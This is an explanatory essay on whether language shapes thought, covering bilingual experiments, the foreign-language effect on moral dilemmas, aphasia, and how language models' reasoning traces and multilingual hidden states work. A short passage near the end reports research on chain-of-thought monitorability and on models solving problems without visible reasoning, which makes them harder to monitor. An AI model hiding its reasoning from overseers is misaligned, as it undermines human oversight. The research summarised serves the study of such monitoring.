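The bilinguals had grown up with Italian and lived in Britain for an average of 4.6 years. Their slips were like those of English speakers in English and like those of Italian speakers in Italian. Kousta and colleagues concluded that the effect of Italian gender does not carry over into English. However, the 95% confidence interval for the bilinguals' English slips is wide (22% to 49%), so the experiment could have missed a small carry-over.

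Naming pictures involves speaking, so the task can't show whether gender matters when people aren't speaking. Earlier work by two of the same researchers suggests that it doesn't. They found the effect in words for animals but not in words for artefacts, and they didn't find it when people compared pictures without using words.

### Comparing lengths without a word for "longer"

Bilinguals do not always switch in this way. Greenacre, Defina and colleagues (2024), in *Dedicated comparatives aid comparisons of magnitude*, describe three patterns:

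- Some bilinguals behave like speakers of one language whichever they are using. Children who speak Yucatec Maya and Spanish solve spatial tasks like Maya monolinguals in both languages.
- Others switch with the language of the test, as the Italian-English bilinguals did.
- Others fall in between. Bilingual speakers of Dutch and French tend to sort objects in a way that lies between the habits of the two monolingual groups.

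Whether bilinguals decide differently in another language should depend partly on how language affects the decision. When silent descriptions interfere with a judgement, the language of the test should matter, because it supplies the descriptions. When words help with a task, bilinguals can borrow a useful word from their other language, but some of this help does not transfer easily. Russian-English bilinguals who learned new sums in one language were later more accurate with exact numbers in that language, though not with approximate ones.

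Greenacre and colleagues tested both possibilities with speakers of Pitjantjatjara, a language of central Australia. It has single words only for "one", "two" and "three", and no equivalent of the English "-er". To convey that Anyupa is taller than Uma, speakers say "Anyupa is tall. Uma is short", even if both are tall. Sixteen adults who were fluent in Pitjantjatjara and English judged which of two clouds had more dots and which of two lines was longer. They did this in one language, then in the other at least a day later.

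The language of the instructions made no difference with the dots. Participants wanted to do well, so they counted the dots. As a result, 96 of the 320 responses took more than three seconds, and the researchers excluded these. Participants could presumably count in English even when the instructions were in Pitjantjatjara. With the lines, they were about equally fast in both languages but less accurate in Pitjantjatjara, especially when the lines were long and similar in length.

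This is weak evidence that grammar affects judgement. The researchers had predicted slower or less accurate responses in both tasks, but only one of the four measures showed a difference. The questions also differed, since the English one was which stick "is longer" and the Pitjantjatjara one was closer to "which stick is long?" Participants may have found the Pitjantjatjara question less clear, even if they described the lines to themselves in the same way.

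### Saving 200,000 people in Japanese

Other research tests whether using a foreign language changes people's decisions, regardless of its grammar. Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012), in *The Foreign-Language Effect*, began with a well-known inconsistency in how people treat risk. People choose between two medicines for a disease that will otherwise kill 600,000 people. Medicine A will save 200,000 of them, while medicine B has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose A. But when they are told that 400,000 people will die with A, which is the same outcome, many choose B.

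The researchers gave the problem to 121 American students who had started learning Japanese at an average age of 17. Of those who read it in English, 77% chose the sure option when the problem mentioned lives saved and 47% when it mentioned deaths. Among those who read it in Japanese, the wording made no reliable difference. The researchers found the same pattern in Koreans using English and in English speakers using French, with a version of the problem about jobs.

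People who barely understood the text might have answered at random, which would also remove the effect of the wording. To check this, Keysar and colleagues gave the jobs problem to 84 English speakers in Spanish. About as many chose the sure option when the problem mentioned jobs saved (75%) as when it mentioned jobs lost (71%). But only 14% chose the sure option when it saved just 1,000 jobs and the gamble was much better, so they had evidently understood the choice. However, their answers were consistent because most preferred the safe option under either wording, which people under mental strain also tend to do.

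In two experiments with bets, however, people took more risks in a foreign language. Korean students accepted 67% of a series of favourable imaginary bets in English and 57% in Korean. In the other experiment, American students received $15 and could repeatedly stake a dollar on a coin toss to win $1.50. They took the bet 71% of the time in Spanish and 54% in English. So a foreign language doesn't simply make people more cautious. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review of this research, notes that the effect is often absent when people see only a number and a pie chart instead of a story.

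### Pushing a man off a footbridge

The most studied example is a moral dilemma. A runaway train is heading for five people and will kill them unless someone pushes a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. In another version, someone can pull a switch that diverts the train to a track where it will kill one person. Both choices sacrifice one person to save five, but most people would pull the switch and few would push the man.

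Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, put the footbridge dilemma to 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel. They randomly assigned each person to their native language or a foreign one. In their native language, 20% said they would push the man, compared with 33% in a foreign language. In a second experiment, with 725 Spanish and English speakers, the figures were 18% and 44%.

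The switch dilemma helped check whether people were answering at random. Guessing would move every result towards 50%, raising the share who would push the man but lowering the share who would pull the switch. The share who would pull the switch barely changed, from 81% in a native language to 80% in a foreign one. In the second experiment, everyone in a classroom used the same language. Classmates may resemble each other, so the 725 students provide less independent evidence than they would if each had been assigned a language separately.

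### How well has the effect held up?

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find a much smaller effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 46 samples with 9,672 participants. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. It was 0.32 for "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge, and there was no reliable effect for "impersonal" ones such as the switch. An effect of 0.32 would raise the share of people willing to push the man from 20% to about 30%, a much smaller increase than the jump from 18% to 44%. *Beyond Trolleyology* cites a meta-analysis in which even the effect for personal dilemmas was below the usual threshold for a small effect.

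The reviews disagree about whether proficiency matters. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi and Russo, 2021) found that using a foreign language affects both moral choices and risk aversion, but that proficiency did not change the effect on moral choices. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) found that more proficient speakers were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 studies and concluded that the effect is consistent at intermediate proficiency but not at high proficiency.

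The latest test, *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026), found no effect of language on decisions. The researchers registered the hypotheses and analyses for its two studies in advance. The participants were native English speakers in the United States who also spoke Spanish. They gave a quick answer to each moral dilemma, rated how certain they felt, and then answered again with no time limit.

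In the first study, 150 people answered 24 dilemmas. The odds of choosing to sacrifice someone were almost the same in both languages (odds ratio 0.98, where 1 means no difference). But those using Spanish took an average of 16.6 seconds to reconsider, compared with 9.0 seconds for those using English. They also felt less certain and changed their answers more often.

The second study, with 121 people, tried to separate two motives. Half of its dilemmas set a rule against harming someone against a better outcome. In the other half, the harm would achieve too little to be worthwhile, so both considerations favoured saying no. Two scores follow from how often a person says no:

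*U* = share of "no" when both agree − share of "no" when they conflict

*D* = share of "no" when they conflict / (1 − *U*)

*U* measures how much the outcome changes the answer, and *D* measures how often the person follows the rule when the outcome does not decide it. Someone who says no to 90% of the dilemmas where the rule and the outcome agree, and to 60% of those where they conflict, has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Neither score differed reliably between the languages. Responses were again slower in Spanish, with first answers taking 32 seconds instead of 20. This time, however, people were not reliably less certain in Spanish and did not change their minds more often.

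These results are evidence against a general effect of using a second language, but weaker evidence against an effect in less proficient speakers. Hu and colleagues tested fairly proficient people who had started learning Spanish at about age seven on average, whereas Costa's first group had started their foreign language at about 14. In the second study, participants with a larger gap between their English and their Spanish had lower *D* scores. People with poor Spanish may also have dropped out. Only 59 of the 150 people in the first study's final sample had used Spanish, and in the second study the Spanish group rated their Spanish higher than the English group rated theirs.

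### Less feeling, more thought or less understanding?

Keysar and Costa both favour the explanation that people feel weaker emotions in a foreign language. Reprimands and taboo words produce a smaller skin response when people hear them in a foreign language, even if they understand them fully. Pushing a man is more upsetting than pulling a switch, so this explanation predicts that using a foreign language will affect decisions in the footbridge dilemma but have little or no effect in the switch dilemma.

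However, *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* tested this account more directly in three studies. Using a foreign language weakened emotions about both dilemmas but changed choices only in the footbridge dilemma, and the weaker emotions did not explain the change. Hu and colleagues also describe research on Venetian, a regional language that its speakers learn in infancy alongside Italian. People were more willing to sacrifice someone when they used Venetian, although their emotions were just as strong.

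Another explanation is that the effort of using a foreign language makes people deliberate more. If so, they should do better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a subgroup of Costa's participants, 60% of those using a foreign language solved at least one of three such puzzles, compared with 47% of those using their native language, but other studies found no difference. The slow responses in the 2026 studies are also ambiguous, because the recorded times included reading the dilemma, which takes these participants longer in Spanish whether or not they deliberate more.

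People may also understand a foreign language less well. The switch dilemma and the 14% result show that participants grasped the basic choice, but someone can follow the numbers and still miss details or imagine the scene less vividly. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable* questions the usual interpretation partly on these grounds. It cites a meta-analysis of 44 studies in which interfering with people's thinking reduced the quality of moral judgement without reliably changing which outcome they chose. In *Revisiting the foreign language effect on moral decision-making*, Feng, Liu and Nolasco (2025) raise the related problem that some answers fit neither the moral rule nor the better outcome, and could distort the measured effect.

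Several studies found that a foreign language reduces concern for outcomes as well as for rules. This fits poorer processing better than more deliberation, which should have increased concern for outcomes. But weaker emotion could also reduce both, if people want to save the five partly out of sympathy for them. No single explanation covers all the results, and more than one may be right.

### Why a foreign language is not a Whorfian cause

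None of the three explanations depends on a feature of a particular language. In terms of the two-part schema, they involve no distinction that Spanish requires and English leaves optional. Costa and colleagues could test whether it matters which language is used because their second experiment included native speakers of both Spanish and English. The table shows how many participants said they would push the man.

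| Native language | Dilemma in English | Dilemma in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| English | 18% | 40% |
| Spanish | 47% | 19% |

Each group was more willing to push in its foreign language. If something in Spanish grammar, or in the culture that Spanish brings to mind, made people more willing to push, the figures in the Spanish column would be higher for both groups. Zhu and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between language families. Circi and Russo found that the similarity of a person's two languages mattered, but similarity is a relation between two languages, not a feature of one. The result is therefore an effect of language on judgement, but it is not linguistic relativity in the strict sense.

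Foreignness can also complicate tests of grammar's effects. If bilinguals save more or judge lines better in one language, it might be because they learned it first. This doesn't explain the slips with animal names, because monolingual English and Italian speakers differed in the same way. It also probably doesn't explain the Pitjantjatjara result, since 15 of the 16 participants had learned Pitjantjatjara first but were less accurate in it. Experiments on bilinguals and the future tense need a similar check, with native speakers of each language in the pair.

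## How much thinking is done in words, in people and in language models?

In several experiments on people, an effect of language disappeared when participants had to repeat digits, which suggests that they had been silently using words. Such effects could influence nearly everything people think about if they think mostly in words, but should be occasional if they use words only now and then. How much thinking is done in words is also a question for language models, which can write out their reasoning but also do a great deal of computation that never appears as text.

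### Thinking without a language

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in an inner system of symbols that is not English or any other spoken language. It resembles a language because its symbols combine into larger structures, as words combine into sentences. One of his arguments was that a child who hears the word "dog" has to guess which things it applies to, and must be able to represent that guess before knowing the word. On this view, people put their thoughts into English or Korean mainly to communicate them, and speakers of the two languages can have the same thought.

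Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, replies that there is little evidence for a single inner language as expressive as a natural one. Even recent defenders of Fodor's idea propose several smaller systems for different mental tasks. Fodor had also dismissed the possibility of learning to reason in a natural language without starting from an inner one. Rothschild offers language models as a counterexample, since they learn to reason in English this way. But a model might develop something like an inner language during training, so the counterexample only concerns whether an inner language has to come before a natural one.

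The evidence from infants depends less on theory. Psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke infer what babies expect to happen from where they look and what they reach for. Their research suggests that people divide the world into objects, agents and causes before they can talk. Very small numbers and the idea of "more" don't seem to require language either, but exact numbers above three seem to require some kind of symbol. That fits the mistakes Pirahã speakers made when they had to remember larger sets.

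### Reasoning after severe language loss

To find out whether adults need language for logic or mathematics, researchers study people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, usually a stroke. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many cases of people who had lost much of their grammar and vocabulary but could still solve mathematical problems, reason about cause and effect, find their way around and work out what somebody else believed.

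One clear case of somebody losing language but keeping logic would refute the claim that logic requires language. Cases in which people have lost both are weaker evidence, because a stroke may have damaged two neighbouring parts of the brain.

Clear examples are hard to find, however, because few people lose every word. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people with very severe aphasia, S.A. and P.R. Neither could name any of the pictures aloud, and P.R. could write only 2 of 60 names. Yet both scored well when they matched words to pictures or to synonyms, so they still had some words to think with. Most people with aphasia had also used language normally for decades before their stroke. Their cases therefore don't show whether they could have learned to reason without language, and Fedorenko and colleagues limit their conclusion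 to mature brains.

Brain imaging provides a second kind of evidence. Researchers scan each person while they read or hear sentences and strings of made-up words. The areas that respond more to the sentences make up that person's language network, which handles both word meanings and grammar, whether the person is listening, reading or watching sign language. The researchers then give the person other tasks and check whether the same areas respond. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, these areas show little or no response during arithmetic and logic, which engage a separate network used for many kinds of demanding tasks. Another network responds when people reason about other people's minds.

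The separation isn't complete. The study of S.A. and P.R., two people with aphasia, found that healthy people's language networks respond when they think about events in a task without words. S.A. and P.R. provided the evidence that the task doesn't require the network. So people may use language for a task they could do without it.

These findings need not conflict with the verbal interference experiments. Fedorenko and colleagues distinguish the language network from a nearby area that plans speech movements and is insensitive to meaning. Repeating digits uses that area, so it might stop people from silently rehearsing a word even if it has little effect on the language network.

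### The case for inner speech

Many people hear themselves talking when they think. Darwin wrote that a long train of thought can "no more be carried on without the aid of words" than a long calculation without figures. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) connects this experience with an account of child development in which children first talk through problems with older people, then talk to themselves, and eventually do so silently. Children talk to themselves more when a task is hard, and those who do so more tend to solve more problems. That could be because the talking helps, or because children who are good at puzzles are also good at talking.

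Baldo and colleagues also dispute the evidence from aphasia. They compared two groups of people who had had a left-hemisphere stroke, 37 with aphasia and 23 without. In the task that required the most reasoning, participants arranged pictures to make a story, such as one about people cooking a meal. The table gives average scores.

| Task | With aphasia | Without aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Put pictures in order to tell a story | 34.8% | 60.8% |
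| Point to what is missing from a drawing | 49.0% | 68.5% |
| Find the matching face | 81% | 84% |

After adjusting for age, education, time since the stroke and the amount of brain damage, the researchers found a statistically significant difference only in the story task. They concluded that language supports complex reasoning, possibly because people use inner speech to keep track of the steps.

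The contrast between the first two tasks is weaker than it sounds. Only the gap of 26 percentage points was statistically significant, but it is not clearly different from the gap of 20. By the test's age norms, 14% of the people with aphasia were significantly impaired at ordering pictures, but 19% were at finding the missing part, which is supposed to require less reasoning. Their strokes had also destroyed about four times as much brain tissue on average, a difference so large that it is hard to adjust for. If language helps with the story task, most of these people evidently managed without their full command of it.

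Baldo and colleagues also tested a woman known as Chelsea, who was born deaf and had no access to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She did well on several visual tasks but poorly at ordering pictures and at Raven's Matrices, a test of choosing the piece that completes a pattern. Her case provides evidence about development, which cases of aphasia in adults can't. But she is one person, and anyone who grows up without language also misses most of what other people teach through it.

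The philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times (2024) that Fedorenko and colleagues had gone too far. He said that someone thinking about democracy might rehearse conversations about it, so language can enhance thought without being necessary for it. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull makes the bolder claim that language creates thoughts and is mainly for communicating with oneself. The evidence from aphasia is a problem for Watumull's position but not for Dove's.

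### What language might add to a mind

Daniel Dennett suggested in 1996 that a mind with language may differ so much from one without it that we shouldn't call both of them minds. He had proposed a mechanism in 1993. Once people attach labels to their experiences, they can compare, sort and associate the labels themselves. Someone who has the words "promise" and "debt", for instance, can ask whether breaking a promise is like failing to pay a debt, without picturing a particular case of either. Spelke and Peter Carruthers have made the related proposal that language lets people combine kinds of knowledge they would otherwise keep apart.

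Rothschild treats the development of AI as a large test of Dennett's idea. He argues that only AI systems trained extensively on language have become good at reasoning across many subjects, while systems trained to recognise faces or play Go have remained specialised. He thinks this is because language leaves out most of the detail. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes roughly 200 bits to store, and a 15-second video of the theft about 12 million. The video also records the thief's coat and the colour of the pavement, which a system would have to learn to ignore before it could infer that the owner will be walking home. Rothschild says one thing that would prove him wrong is a system trained on video, without any language, that continued new scenes with a good grasp of causes, motives and numbers.

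Language models may also succeed because the texts they learn from contain an enormous number of conclusions that people have already reached, together with the reasoning behind them. A model that has read thousands of explanations of why ice floats has learned physics as well as English. Rothschild accepts that models can't learn a language separately from the information in it. The models' success therefore supports the value of other people's writing at least as much as the value of words as a medium of thought. Rothschild also draws a more moderate conclusion about people than Dennett did. He thinks language makes some inferences easier, which is compatible with the finding of Fedorenko and colleagues that no form of thought tested so far requires language.

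### What this means for the weak form

Fedorenko and colleagues point out that claims about language and thought differ in how much of thought they cover, and on whether language is necessary or only helpful, whether the important features belong to all languages or to particular ones, and whether language matters only during development or throughout life. The evidence from aphasia and imaging is strongest against claims that language is necessary for thought, and the weak Sapir-Whorf hypothesis is not one of them.

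The hypothesis can be true even if most thought is wordless. An English speaker remembers a shade of green mostly through visual memory, but the word "green" shifts the remembered shade a little. Someone without the word could also remember the shade, but this doesn't count against the hypothesis, because a word can affect the memory of people who use it even if they could remember without it.

The weak form could also be false even if people thought entirely in words. If every English thought had a Korean equivalent that led to the same conclusions, people would need a language to think, but it would make no difference which language they had. Similarly, a language model's reasoning trace could affect its answer even if the language of the trace did not.

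### How writing a trace can change an answer

Philosophers disagree about whether language models think at all. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, suggest that if models do think, their thinking is probably purely associative, with one thought leading to another without rational inference. But researchers can study the causal question without settling this, by asking whether a model gives different answers after different reasoning traces.

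Suppose a model receives the question: "A shop has 23 boxes of 17 pens and sells 140 pens. How many are left?" It might compute the answer within its layers and write "251" straight away, or it might first write "23 × 17 = 391" and then subtract 140.

In the second case, the trace serves as memory, because once the model has written "391", it can use that number without working it out again.

The trace also lets the model do more steps in sequence. While a model computes one token, information moves only from the first layer to the last. In a model with 40 layers, an answer given straight away can depend on at most 40 layers of computation in sequence. If the model writes a token first, that token enters at the first layer when the model computes the next one, and another 40 layers can build on the result. With a trace of 100 tokens, the sequence leading to the first token of the answer can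 be as long as 101 × 40 = 4,040 layers. A trace may therefore let a model easily solve a problem it otherwise couldn't, when the problem's steps depend on one another.

A language model passes very little information from its last layer back to its first. The last layer's hidden state may contain thousands of numbers, but the model reduces it to one token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, which is about 17 bits. Each layer can also use the hidden states of earlier tokens, but only those from the layer directly below it. In a standard model, a result that first appears in the last layer can therefore return to the first layer only as text. To work on that result from the first layer again, the model has to put it into the words or symbols of some language, so the choice of language could matter.

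### Changing the language of the trace

Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce many different traces. The overall probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* is

p(a|q) = Σ p(r|q) p(a|q,r)

where the sum covers every possible trace *r*. The first factor is the probability that the model writes that trace, and the second is the probability that it gives the answer after writing it.

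For example, a student asks a model whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam. Suppose, for simplicity, that every trace is about either loyalty or fairness. The model recommends reporting the friend 20% of the time after a trace about loyalty and 80% of the time after one about fairness. If 70% of its English traces are about loyalty, the overall probability that it recommends reporting the friend is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. If only half of its Spanish traces are about loyalty, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50. The reasoning language changes how likely the same model is to recommend reporting the friend, because it changes how likely each kind of trace is.

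The reasoning language might also affect the second factor. A trace about loyalty and a Spanish translation that makes the same points could lead to different recommendations. Researchers can test this by pasting each version into a standard model, which responds to a pasted trace exactly as it would if it had written the same tokens itself. They can't give a person somebody else's train of thought in a comparable way.

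The formula also implies that changing the reasoning language can have a large effect only when the answer depends heavily on the trace. The overall probability is a weighted average, so it must lie between the lowest and highest values of p(a|q,r). If every trace in either language led to a given recommendation between 49% and 51% of the time, changing the language could shift its probability by at most two percentage points.

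Researchers have to make the model reason in the chosen language, which they call language forcing. They may give an instruction, supply the opening words of the trace, or train the model further. An instruction such as "reason in Spanish" becomes part of the input, so it changes *q* as well as *r* and might affect the answer by itself.

### How far do answers depend on the trace?

A model may write a convincing trace without using it. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) warns against assuming that whatever is good at language must be good at thought, and it would be a similar mistake to assume that a convincing trace produced the answer. The model might have computed 251 within its layers and then written a plausible calculation. One test is to change "391" to "381" in the trace. If the model then answers 241, it used the number in the trace, but if it still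 answers 251, it either did not use the number or corrected the error.

There is some evidence that what a model writes down affects its accuracy. In *On the Thinking-Language Modeling Gap in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sentences like "The manager promoted the housekeeper because she appreciated the dedication" and asked whom "she" referred to. They added sentences that made the right answer easier to find, or irrelevant ones that made it harder. When told to think step by step, the model got 76% right in the easiest version and 48% in the hardest, about the same as guessing.

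They then told the model to restate the relevant information as it reasoned. Accuracy in the easiest version rose by 11 percentage points, even though the model used fewer tokens. This suggests that the content of a trace can matter more than its length. But the gain was only 3 points in the hardest version, and accuracy fell slightly in two of the nine versions. The experiment compared only English prompts, so it isn't evidence that the reasoning language has an effect, though it makes such an effect more plausible.

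How much a model relies on its trace varies. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) proposes several levels of necessity instead of a yes or no. Training can also change how much a model relies on its trace. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for writing traces that had high mutual information with their outputs. Mutual information measures how much knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. In the English version of the cheating example, the uncertainty about the recommendation is 0.96 bits, and knowing whether the trace was about loyalty or fairness reduces it by 0.24 bits. If the trace had no influence on the recommendation, the reduction would be zero. The training made traces more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose traces had not previously been degraded.

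Models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, this research found that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model tested earlier. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture help models reason without writing out their steps.

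If a model can reliably solve a problem without writing anything, the language of its reasoning trace can have little effect on the solution. This inference is weaker for questions without a right answer. A model can easily answer a question such as whether to report a friend without writing a trace, but its answer might still be different if it writes one first.

### Two versions of the claim for models

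The weak hypothesis could apply to language models in two ways. In the *lasting* version, the languages of the training text give a model habits that persist whatever language it is using. In the *temporary* version, the language a model reasons in affects its answer, but the effect disappears when the model reasons in another language. Khalidi suggests that the corresponding processes in people, those that use language as they happen and those that don't, may have nothing important in common. If so, evidence for one version in models would not be evidence for the other.

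The closest human parallel to the lasting version is the finding that children who speak both Yucatec Maya and Spanish solve spatial tasks like Maya monolinguals in both languages. A model might similarly carry habits from English texts into its reasoning in Swahili, especially if its hidden states are largely shared across languages. In people, such habits may take years to form. Khalidi cites a study in which Spanish-speaking and French-speaking children did not reliably choose a man's or a woman's voice to match a noun's gender until about the age of seven. However, their choices may reflect only their knowledge of grammar.

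Liu and colleagues describe one way that a model might acquire a lasting habit. English speakers can say that "increasing temperature leads to expansion in gas volume when pressure is controlled". A model learning to predict this sentence has to predict the expansion before it reaches the condition about pressure. The best it can do is average over the possible pressures:

p(volume | temperature) = Σ p(pressure) p(volume | temperature, pressure)

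Liu and colleagues argue that a model trained on many sentences that state a conclusion before all its premises learns to draw conclusions from incomplete premises. Japanese normally puts a condition before the main clause, so a model trained mostly on Japanese might do this less often. This is speculation, but such an effect would come from the grammar of Japanese and not from what Japanese texts are about.

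The closest parallel to the temporary version is the experiment with Italian-English bilinguals, whose slips in naming animals followed Italian gender only when they spoke Italian. Verbal interference is the reverse test because it keeps people from using words, much as an experimenter can keep a model from writing a trace. The foreign-language effect is a weaker parallel because it doesn't depend on the features of a particular language.

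Even these parallels are loose. The bilinguals had to say the animals' names, whereas much of the human debate is about silent thought. A model that writes a trace is more like a person who has to work through a problem on paper in a given language. Language might have more influence in that situation, as Slobin's thinking for speaking would predict. On Slobin's account, the influence soon fades in people, whereas a trace can influence a model for as long as it stays in the input. It has no effect on a later conversation unless someone supplies it again.

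The difference between people and models is larger for the lasting version of the hypothesis. Children learn about dogs, falling cups and angry parents by seeing and touching things, and they have some of these concepts before they have the words. A model trained only on text has no such experience. It also begins with far less built-in structure than a child, as Rothschild notes, and learns from vastly more text than anyone could read. Language might therefore influence such a model much more than it influences a person. But the model also learned everything else it knows from the same texts, so it is harder to tell how much of their influence is due to the language.

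Thinking is also harder to test apart from language in a model than in a person. Researchers can ask someone with aphasia to compose music, as *Large Language Models* (2023) points out, but a text model can respond only in text. Even if researchers stop the model from writing out its reasoning, the question, the answer and all its training data are still in some language.

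## Do a model's internal representations depend on the language it is processing?

A model that answers a question in Swahili might turn it into something like English, work out the answer and translate it back. If it did this for every language, it could carry lasting habits from English into all of them. It might instead use hidden states specific to Swahili, in which case the language of the question could affect the answer even without a reasoning trace. Or its hidden states might encode meaning in the same way whatever the language, which would leave less room for either Whorfian effect.

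### Reading and changing hidden states

The simplest way to investigate this is the *logit lens*, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. To choose a token, a model compares its last hidden state with a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

score of a token = *u*₁*h*₁ + *u*₂*h*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*h*ₙ

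Here *h* is the hidden state and *u* is the token's list, and a higher score means a higher probability. The model computes these scores only after the final layer. But hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply the formula to an earlier one to see which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there.

Unlike the logit lens, which only reads hidden states, *activation patching* changes them. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the second run would have translated "lemon" but now translates "book", the copied state contained the information about which word to translate, and the model used it.

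*Steering* adds something to a hidden state instead of replacing it. To make a text more positive, for example, a researcher can calculate

new state = old state + strength × (state for "good" − state for "bad")

If a difference calculated from English words also makes Chinese text more positive, the model probably represents that difference similarly in both languages.

### Does the model work in English?

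The claim that models think in English comes in large part from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024), which applied the logit lens to Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt, which contained no English, gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word *fleur*. The model correctly produced the Chinese word for "flower", but in the middle layers the most probable word under the logit lens was the English "flower".

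In the largest version, which has 80 layers, no language stood out in the first 40. The English word was then more probable than the Chinese word until about layer 70, after which the Chinese word became more probable. The same pattern appeared when the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence, a task that involves no translation.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with concepts, and that its representation of a concept lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. They do not conclude that the model translates everything into English, because the logit lens detects only the part of a hidden state that affects token scores, and this part is small in the middle layers. The rest of the hidden state may contain the context, the language to answer in, or results that later layers use.

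Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) go further in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, arguing that models make their main decisions about meaning in an English-centred space. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. When Llama 3.1 wrote in French about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but French grammatical words such as *du* and *le* appeared without an earlier English equivalent.

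How often this happened depended on the model. In Mandarin, it happened for 41% of the words from Aya-23, which was trained on 23 languages, and 71% of those from Gemma 2, which was trained mainly on English. The Mandarin figures are the easiest to interpret, because some words in the other three languages, such as the Dutch *water*, are spelled the same in English.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals. Steering generally worked best when they calculated it from English sentences, even if the model was writing in another language. They argue that all languages should have worked about equally well if they shared one space. But the models were trained on far more English than Dutch, so their English hidden states may be less noisy, which would give English an advantage even in a shared space.

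The advantage of English is also inconsistent. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, steered Llama 3 towards positive or negative continuations of Spanish and Chinese texts. Steering with the difference between the model's representations of the English words "good" and "bad" worked about as well as using their Spanish or Chinese equivalents.

If the closeness to English comes from the training text, a model trained mostly on Chinese should be closer to Chinese. Wu and colleagues found this in Baichuan-2, even when it processed English text. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) found the same in a version of Llama-2 with extra training on Chinese. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) extends the comparison to mGPT, which was trained on a balanced mix of languages. The table shows which languages the logit lens detects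 in the middle or later layers of these models, before the models settle on the output language.

| Model | Training text | Language detected before the output language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Mostly English | English |
| Baichuan-2 | Mostly Chinese | Chinese |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | Mostly English, then much Chinese | Chinese |
| Aya-23 | Balanced, 23 languages | English most, with several others |
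| BLOOM | Fairly balanced | None clearly |
| mGPT | Balanced | No sign of English |

Language models evidently don't need to work through English. The pattern fits the lasting version of the weak hypothesis, since the training languages still affect a model's internal representations when it uses another language. But a hidden state can be close to the word "flower" without containing any habit that comes from English grammar or vocabulary. These experiments don't show that a model whose middle layers were closer to Chinese would reach different conclusions.

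### Concepts shared between languages

There is evidence for shared representations even when the middle layers cannot be read as words. Wu and colleagues compared the hidden states for 5,260 English sentences with those for their Chinese translations. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The hidden states were more similar for translations than for unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. This was true even of BLOOM, where the logit lens mostly shows meaningless symbols.

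Wu and colleagues compare this shared space to a "semantic hub", a region of the human brain thought to combine information from different senses. They found signs of a similar hub for code, images, sound and arithmetic. In the arithmetic experiment, English number words changed a calculation written entirely in digits. When a model was completing "4=1+", the researchers added the difference between its hidden states for "two" and "three" in English. At the best strength, in more than 90% of cases, the model wrote 2 instead of 3 and then added "+1" to correct the sum.

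In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used patching to test whether a model can change a concept without changing the language. They took a hidden state from a prompt that asked Llama-2 to translate "book" from German to Italian, and copied it into a prompt that asked it to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. When they copied the state from an early layer, the model still wrote the Chinese word for "lemon". From about layer 12 it wrote *limone*, the Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 16 it wrote *libro*, the Italian for "book", so the model had determined the output language at an earlier layer than the concept.

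This result could mean that the model has a single representation of books, or that it has a German one that it can convert into Italian. To decide between these explanations, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for "book" from five prompts with different languages. If every language had its own representation, the average should have been incoherent. Instead, the average made the model more likely to produce the correct Chinese word. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages didn't help, so the gain came from combining languages.

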